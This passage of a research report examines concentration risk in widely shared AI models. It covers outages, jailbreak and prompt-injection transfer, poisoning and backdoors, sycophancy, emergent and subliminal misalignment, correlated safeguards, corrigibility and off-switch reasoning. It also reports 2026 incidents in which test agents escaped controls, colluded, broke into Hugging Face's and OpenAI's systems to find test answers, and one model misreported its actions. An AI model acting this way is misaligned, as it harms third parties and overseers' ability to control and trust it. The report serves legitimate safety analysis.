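Late on 9 June 2025, a scheduled update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers cut many of them off from the network. The update restarted a program that manages network connections, which clashed with another program and deleted the servers' routes to other machines. OpenAI reports that, at the worst point, about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, as did about 25% of requests through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. Full recovery took 15 hours and 24 minutes.

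Engineers spent almost all of that time on repair. Alerts reached them immediately, but they had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers and had to reinstall their software. In the terms used earlier, *d* was close to zero, and customers with no other provider had to wait.

The best-known comparison from outside AI is the 2024 outage that the Zurich report used as its leading example. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs on its customers' own computers, and on 19 July it released a faulty update that crashed many of those computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already installed it crashed before they could receive a correction, so staff had to go from machine to machine and delete the faulty file by hand. Six days after the release, about 97% of the Windows computers that ran the program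 were back online.

A provider that runs its model on its own servers can avoid most of that manual work by undoing a bad change centrally. This ability is the main reply to worries about technical faults in shared systems, and past incidents partly support it. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a routing mistake that engineers removed within minutes, and OpenAI (2026) describes a similar one. During an outage of Anthropic's Claude models, engineers found the cause 8 minutes after the first public notice and had a fix in place after 18 minutes, according to the official updates quoted in IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The service took another hour to look normal.

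Repairs don't always hold. OpenAI (2026) reports that its engineers reversed a faulty configuration in July 2026, but a bug let an automatic process restore it about an hour and a half later. Two days earlier, a network failure at an infrastructure provider had disrupted the company's services. As they recovered, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic disrupted them again (OpenAI, 2026).

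| Incident | What went wrong | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 24 June 2025 | Wrong routing rule | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI, 14 July 2026 | Too much traffic sent to too few servers | 40 minutes |
| Anthropic, 23 November 2026 | Errors across many models | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| OpenAI, 25 July 2026 | Incompatible configuration | 51 minutes, then 34 more when the fault returned |
| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | Failed maintenance at an infrastructure provider | 6 hours 42 minutes |
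| OpenAI, 9–10 June 2025 | Update to the servers' operating system | 15 hours 24 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Faulty update on customers' computers | 78 minutes to withdraw it, about six days to bring back 97% of computers |

These few incidents are not a representative sample, but the quick recoveries mostly came when engineers could reverse a setting, and the slow ones when they had to rebuild machines or depended on another company.

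Infrastructure faults can also affect several providers. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages on the same morning. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that it's unusual for all three to go down at once. SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which suggests that other companies were using capacity there. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), no common cause has been publicly confirmed, so the overlap may have been partly a coincidence.

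Providers can limit the reach of a bad update by trying it on a few users first. After the July 2026 failure, OpenAI planned longer periods of testing and monitoring before a configuration change reaches everyone. This works well if the fault shows up during the trial, but the trial may end before anyone notices that an update has made a model's answers slightly worse.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation. It is the quiet kind of failure described earlier, with a long *d*, and monitoring that checks only whether the service responds will miss it. To catch it, a firm has to check the answers and decide in advance how wrong they can be before it counts the service as failed. The recovery times in the table don't cover such failures.

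Faults do more damage when a system acts on its own. Users of a chatbot that goes down can ask again later, but an agent that is moving passengers to new flights may stop after cancelling the old bookings and before making the new ones. If every copy stops at once, thousands of travellers could be left without a seat, and restarting the model won't necessarily complete the rebookings.

An agent that keeps running with a fault can be worse because, as Shelby points out, its errors spread at machine speed before a person can step in. Suppose 10,000 firms use an agent that pays 20 invoices an hour for each of them, and a bad update makes it send one payment in 50 to the wrong account. If the provider reverses the update after 51 minutes, as OpenAI did with its faulty configuration, the agent will have made about 3,400 wrong payments. The reversal stops further errors, but the affected firms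 still have to recover their money. The more a system does in its customers' own accounts and computers, the more its failures resemble the CrowdStrike outage, in which the provider quickly did its part of the repair but customers took a long time to do theirs.

### Attacks that work more than once

Finding a weakness in a model may take an attacker a lot of work, but reusing it takes little. Suppose it costs €100,000 to find an attack that earns €10 from each customer of a model. Attacking a model with 5,000 customers would lose €50,000, while attacking one with a million customers could bring in €10 million. A model's popularity may therefore raise its chance of failure, which the earlier calculations leave out by fixing that chance at 1%. Since the first use may reveal the weakness, an attacker also has a reason to strike many customers at once, before the provider can respond.

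However, a large provider has more money for testing and sees attempted attacks against all its customers, so it can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. Size alone doesn't determine whether attackers or defenders gain more.

How far an attack spreads depends on whether it works only on copies of one model or on other models too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this under controlled conditions in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse.) They took 75 models from separate pretraining runs, three on each of 25 text collections. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.) They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in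 a different order each time, producing 150 models. They then tried about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and compared how often each prompt worked.

For two models from the same pretraining run, the success rates of the prompts had a correlation of 0.984, so almost exactly the same prompts worked on both. For models from separate runs on the same text, the correlation fell to 0.811. When the text also differed, it was only slightly lower, at 0.779. The pretraining run therefore seems to affect which prompts break a model much more than the text does.

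That is bad news for products that share a base model, though real products differ by more than the order of their safety examples. It is only moderately reassuring for other products, because a correlation of 0.779 is still high. When the researchers took the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a different run with different text, the prompts still worked 92% as often. The most effective type of attack varied more between models. Of 91 general attack patterns, the most effective one on one model was also the most effective on another 67% of the time when both models came from the same run, but only 27% of the time when they came from different runs on the same text.

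All 150 models were small and had the same design and safety training. Models from rival companies differ in many more ways, so attacks probably carry over between them less often. Public competitions give some idea of how often attacks carry over between commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that most successful attacks were closely tailored to one model and one task, but that a significant minority needed only small changes to work elsewhere. One attack succeeded on 45% to 58% of the tasks tested with three Google models, and on 33% with a Cohere model and a Meta model.

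A later competition tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

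Some strategies worked on models from several companies and on 21 of the 41 tasks, but the researchers also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and on none of the closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. No single rate therefore describes how often attacks carry over between models. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on the next, which may make attacks look more portable than they are.

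In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find. If that holds outside competitions, attackers who put ten times as much effort into a model will succeed about ten times as often until its provider improves the defences. The competition's success rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. The models tested also date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

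Central repair also helps against attacks. The organisers gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models, so that it could strengthen those models for all its customers. But fixing a model is harder than reversing a setting. A provider can quickly block a known attack, but a slightly different one may still exploit the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences that had seemed to stop every attack. Neither competition measured how long developers took to repair a weakness, so repair times can't be compared with the recovery times for outages.

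An attack on an agent can produce a payment, a deleted file or a change to a company's software, while an attack on a chatbot mostly produces bad text that somebody still has to use. Attacks on agents may also take longer to discover, because users tend to read an agent's final answer and not the long record of what it did. One malicious web page could compromise every agent that visits it, and Dziemian and colleagues mention earlier work on attacks that copy themselves from one agent to the next. More capable models won't necessarily resist better, since a model's ability was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack in both competitions.

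### Corrupted training data

Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can try to plant documents there that teach future models a hidden behaviour, a technique called poisoning. The behaviour usually depends on a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so the model seems normal until the trigger appears. Products built on a poisoned base model may inherit the behaviour, even if their makers never saw the documents.

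In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning in pretraining (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Larger models are normally trained on more text, and the largest in the main comparison was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

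In the new experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of documents the attacker planted, not on their share of the text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. A hundred documents weren't enough to plant the behaviour reliably, but 250 were at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the text for the largest models.

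When the trigger phrase appeared, the model produced gibberish, a narrow behaviour that would be little more than a nuisance in most products. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a separate test, they poisoned the fine-tuning data of an existing model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

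Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also left open whether a behaviour planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This second question matters a great deal for concentration risk, because products built on a poisoned base model would be safe from the behaviour if later training removed it.

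Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agents run a command of the attacker's choosing when they encountered a trigger. In the most successful version, the largest model did so at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test tasks, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a different kind of trigger, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of tasks.

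These results required about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of poisoned text, or 0.1% of the total, while the gibberish attack in the earlier study used about 420,000 tokens across 250 documents. But the newer attack still worked some of the time on the largest model when the researchers cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

Clean training sometimes removes a planted behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one during fine-tuning and found that a further stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, switched it off. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the same type of training reduced the attack's success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%, possibly because they had planted the behaviour much earlier, in pretraining. But the two experiments also used different models and planted different behaviours.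 A company that fine-tunes somebody else's base model can't rely on its own clean data to remove a problem it doesn't know about.

Poisoning is also more dangerous in systems that can act, since a command run on a customer's machine can do far more harm than a paragraph of gibberish. The attack grew more effective as models got larger, and Hu and colleagues warn that this could continue in the leading models. Their evidence comes from three small models, so it doesn't show how far the trend goes.

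Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage against poisoning because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Getting documents into the training data is also harder than writing them. Here too, the developer of a widely used base model can afford a more thorough inspection.

But the developer has to know what to look for. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability (58.5% and 58.3% on average for the largest size), so those tests did not reveal the problem. If nobody enters the trigger, a planted behaviour could stay hidden for as long as people use the model. Once someone finds it, going back to the previous version won't help if that version was trained on the same documents. The developer may have to remove them and repeat months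 of training, and companies that fine-tuned the old model would then have to fine-tune and test the new one.

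## Alignment: wrong aims copied wherever a model is used

An attacker has to plant a hidden behaviour, but a model can learn a bad tendency in ordinary training, when its developer rewards something slightly different from what the developer wants. The model then behaves as it was trained to, and every copy has the same tendency, which may show only in situations that the developer's tests didn't cover.

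Mistakes caused by misalignment add up across a model's users, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out. If a model that advises households on loans sometimes misreads a figure, it will tell some households to borrow too much and others too little. If training has taught it to favour borrowing, most of its bad advice will be to borrow too much. Asking again won't help much, because the second answer comes from the same weights. Copies of the model don't need to communicate to give the same bad advice, and banks would see many customers fall behind on their loans at once.

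### From a training signal to a habit

Developers can't write "give honest advice" directly into a model's weights, so they train it with examples and scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers written by people or existing models. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects how the model behaves.

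The scores only approximate what the developer wants, and changing how they are combined can change which answer wins. Suppose a developer scores answers out of ten for accuracy and for how much users like them. A frank answer gets 10 for accuracy and 4 for liking, and a flattering one gets 7 and 9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 8.8 to 7.4. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 8 to 7. The flattering answer wins whenever liking makes up more than 37.5% of the total.

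Training a model on scored answers adjusts weights that it also uses for other questions, which tends to strengthen whatever the high-scoring answers had in common. If those answers all agreed with the user, the model may become more agreeable even on subjects that nobody scored. Developers want models to generalise, because nobody could score an answer to every possible question, but a mistake in the scoring can spread in the same way.

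Once the provider releases the model, every product that uses it has the tendency, and companies that fine-tune the model start from it too.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

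The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. As with the invented scores, training could favor flattery without anybody choosing it.

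OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally gave good results, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were good.

The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just pushed the model to earn better ones. A model that flatters people should do well in both the training and the trial, since both reward responses that users like.

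By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about two days from the full release to detect the problem, and roughly two more to fix it completely.

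Central control spread the faulty version within two days, but it also let one company withdraw it in about one.

The quick recovery also depended on the kind of fault. People noticed this one within a weekend, and OpenAI still had a better version to go back to. If the update had flattered only people who asked about stopping a medicine, the general reaction might have stayed favourable for months. The rollback couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice. If 100 million people had used the flattering version and one in 100,000 had taken a harmful step because of it, that would be 1,000 people.

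OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a release. It also acknowledged a responsibility to adjust "with so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The flattering model did more of what its reward favoured, but training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

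*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated and extended the experiment. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each type of answer in each subject, then gave each copy 44 test prompts, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

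The models trained on correct answers stayed aligned, while those trained on wrong answers became misaligned, whatever the subject. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot in a dataset. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also made it misaligned.

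The misaligned models behave badly only some of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice with 168 questions outside their training subjects, asking each question eight times. The rates of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively.

The effect also depends on how much of the data is bad. Wang and colleagues found that health advice caused mild misalignment when 25% of the answers were wrong, but code did so only at 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time. A few mistakes in a large, varied dataset may therefore do little harm, while a narrow dataset full of mistakes is riskier.

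To find out why narrow training has such broad effects, Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The most influential pattern they found, which they called a "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people in pretraining, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty characters because they make bad advice more likely, so the model also takes on the rest of their behaviour.

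If this is right, products that share a base model also share a dormant bad character, which different kinds of bad data could bring out. A bank's assistant and a garage's assistant could go wrong in similar ways even if their makers had no training examples in common. If the base model's developer trains it on bad data before release, every product starts with the problem. But one detector might work for many products that share a base model, because the toxic-persona pattern separated misaligned models from aligned ones in every subject the team examined.

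This kind of misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A company that fine-tunes a misaligned base model on its own good data might therefore remove the misalignment without knowing it was there. It can't count on this if the model has a planted trigger. However, the misalignment in these experiments came from a short period of fine-tuning, and tendencies that form during longer training may be harder to remove.

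The same experiments showed that the tests can miss signs of misalignment. With only 5% bad data, the toxic-persona pattern was already more active, but the models scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks also scored 0%, even though other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

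A careful person could recognise insecure code or bad medical advice in a dataset, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and have it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then tends to prefer owls too.

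Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found that it largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation is that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to generate similar numbers, its weights tend to change in the same direction as the teacher's. If the student starts from different weights, the same numbers may push them in an unrelated direction.

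Later experiments support the finding that traits pass more easily between models with the same base model, but show that they can sometimes pass between models with different ones. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained student models on one million sequences of numbers generated by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few per cent, but had not done so in any of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

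Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose makers had varied one part of pretraining at a time. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal, and compared this with the likelihood for control students that had learned from a teacher without that preference. The table gives some of their results.

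| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A common origin makes a large difference here, as it did for jailbreaks, which carried over best between models from the same pretraining run. But the advantage depends on the training method. Tang and colleagues also had the student write ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in a comparison of small models, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. Developers increasingly use this method, a form of distillation, to train one model with the help of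 another.

Misalignment can pass between models in the same way as a liking for owls. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made a Llama model respond badly to requests about medicine or sport. They had this teacher answer harmless questions on many topics, used another AI model to remove any answers that looked misaligned, and trained a fresh copy of the original Llama, the student, on the rest. On test questions about medicine and sport, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, the teacher 83.3% and the student 57.6%. When the teacher answered only maths problems, the student's rate was 25.6%, even though it had more than six times as many training examples. Aligned teachers also brought misaligned students almost back to normal.

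Some researchers doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable way for traits to spread. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student of a teacher model that preferred wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did transmit a preference by training all the weights, but only in a very small model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially no effect in one model, Ministral, so it may be possible to build models that resist it.

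The risk is greatest among products from one provider, which may use a large model to generate training data for its smaller, cheaper ones. A bad tendency in the large model could spread through the provider's whole range, even if staff check every training example for signs of it. Number sequences transmit traits only weakly between rival providers' models, but ordinary text has transmitted them better in some experiments. Providers that train on text from one another's models could therefore pick up the same tendency.

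### Safeguards with the same weakness

No alignment technique is completely reliable, so developers often combine several so that one may work when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where any one working safeguard is enough to prevent disaster. If the safeguards fail independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

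Even a slight correlation between failures removes most of the benefit of having ten safeguards. Suppose 1% of each safeguard's failures come from an event that disables all ten. All ten then fail together about one time in 1,000, which is ten million times as often as if they were independent. In this example, the ten safeguards give no more protection than three independent ones.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques to see how much they have in common. In the standard one, people score a model's answers. In another, an AI system scores them according to written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model, such as those linked to honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions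 but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, then uses the results to train a stronger model.

Dung and Mai then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
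| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
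| Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training for good behaviour generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The table contains 27 of the 49 possible combinations. It leaves out three that Dung and Mai mark as unclear. Their discussion also suggests that iterated amplification might suffer from pretended alignment and collusion, although they don't count these in their own summary table.

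Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer that combined them would gain less protection than the number of techniques suggests. They are also the cheapest and easiest to add to current training methods. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses in the table, but they cost more or may produce less capable systems. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because they share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice.

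The analysis concerns safeguards within one system, but it is also relevant to the choice of provider. Training on human feedback is so common that it creates a correlation risk. A customer who changes providers may get new weights and servers but still rely on the same technique.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is theoretical, and they didn't measure how often any technique fails or how likely any of the conditions is. Two techniques with the same weakness can still fail at different times, and some weaknesses are less serious than others. Emergent misalignment, for example, is a weakness of four techniques, but in the experiments a little good data usually reversed it. They also left out monitoring and other protections that work after training. Their table can help developers find safeguards with different weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much safer a combination would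 be.

### What tests can find

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in 2025, but they led the company to shelve a newer model in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

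The best time to find such a fault is before release, when no customers depend on the model. The second fault would have been especially troublesome in a widely used product, because users who relied on the model's account of its actions would have taken longer to notice the first fault. The decision is evidence that tests can work, but also that a leading developer's training methods still don't reliably produce a model it considers safe to release.

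One clear failure proves that a fault exists, but passing tests only limits how common the fault can be. A test result that is good enough for a small product may therefore not be good enough for a widely used model. If a model passes *n* tests typical of real use without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would pass all *n* tests about 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product with 100 conversations a day would have about one failure a month, while a model with 100 million conversations a day would have 30,000 failures a day.

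This calculation doesn't apply if the tests differ from real use in a way that affects the model's behaviour. That could happen with a model that only pretends to be aligned. As Dung and Mai describe it, such a model would behave well so that people would release it or make it more capable, then cause harm once they could no longer stop it. They treat this as a hypothesis supported by some tentative evidence.

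If a widely used model did this, every product built on it would have the same wrong aim. More tests of the same kind might not help, because the model could pass those too. Examining its internal activity might reveal more, as it did for the models that scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts.

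## Controllability: stopping, correcting or replacing a system that much depends on

When a test or a complaint reveals a bad tendency in a model, somebody has to correct the model or take it out of use. This can go wrong if the model doesn't accept correction, or if the people who rely on it can't do without it in the meantime. The two problems look alike because the faulty model keeps running either way, but they need different remedies. For example, training a model to accept correction doesn't help a hospital that has no other way to calculate drug doses while the model is out of use.

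### Systems that accept correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Because the creators' judgment determines what counts as a correction, the system has to cooperate even if it calculates that the correction is a mistake.

A system that pursues almost any goal has some reason to resist being shut down. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if somebody shuts it down first, and that it can disable the shutdown button but loses 1 point for doing so. Disabling the button guarantees 9 points, which is more than the average score from leaving it alone whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 10%. The system doesn't need a survival instinct to prefer disabling the button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains that the problem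 follows directly from expected utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever gives the best score on average.

An obvious fix, called utility indifference, is to give the system exactly as many points for being shut down as it would otherwise have received. If it gets 10 points either way, it gains nothing by disabling the button. But the compensation has to be exact. If shutdown brings only 8 points, the system still gains by disabling the button when a shutdown is more likely than not. If shutdown brings 12, the system gains by getting itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving. Even with exact compensation, it has no reason to give up a fraction of a point to repair a broken button.

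Soares and colleagues wanted a system that shuts down safely when someone presses a shutdown button, has no incentive to cause or prevent this, and passes the same behaviour on to any new system it builds. They couldn't show that any proposal met all these requirements, and they called the problem wide open.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes systems whose goal is to be shut down. Shutdown is easier to define than most goals, and a system that can reach its own off-button would press it instead of gathering resources or harming anyone. The goal would also act as a tripwire, since a system that escaped its operators' control would shut itself down. The drawback, which also appeared at 12 points, is that a system that can't reach the button has a reason to make people press it. The proposal also fits badly with heavy dependence, because even a tripwire that works perfectly causes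 an outage for everyone who relies on the system.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the system unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to serve a human's interests but doesn't know exactly what they are. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

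Suppose the robot has an action in mind that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts regardless, the average result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits, and the human knows whether the action is good or bad, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The average is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

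Waiting is 6 points better than the next best choice, so the robot has a reason to keep the off switch working. The switch lets it benefit from information that only the human has.

A robot that is certain of its action's value no longer has that reason to protect the switch. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it expects the same result whether it waits or not. It behaves the same way if it is certain and wrong, which makes overconfidence dangerous in such a system.

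The value of waiting also depends on the human's judgement. The original analysis made particular assumptions about human error, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended it to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*. At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 4.6, still much better than acting alone. Above 43%, the robot would do better to switch itself off.

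A more reliable robot may have a reason to bypass the human. If its action is good 90% of the time, acting at once is worth 7 on average, and waiting for the human's decision is worth 9 − 11*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. If *e* is above about 18%, a robot whose only goal is to help does better by ignoring the off switch. Error rates that high are plausible because people who supervise a usually reliable system may well become careless.

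The game supports a way of designing AI systems, but it provides little evidence about the language models now in use. Developers don't train these models by having them solve the game, and nobody can tell from a model's weights how uncertain it is about what its users want. Researchers therefore have to observe how the models behave to find out whether they accept limits.

### The incidents of 2026

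In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, and the companies had switched off or reduced the safeguards that protect their released products.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Most of this activity came from a model OpenAI had built for internal research.

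The agents were mainly trying to find the answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly expected a further check. Some refused to take part. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

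A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Engineers rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about, but agents were back on the internet the day the rebuild finished. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first signs and eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI believes that its newer monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

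Most of the delay therefore came from noticing and understanding the problem. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown. However, OpenAI had been unable to restrict the agents, which is also part of controllability. Stopping the main model was straightforward once the company decided to. OpenAI (2026) reported within days that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The model was for internal use only, so no customer lost a service.

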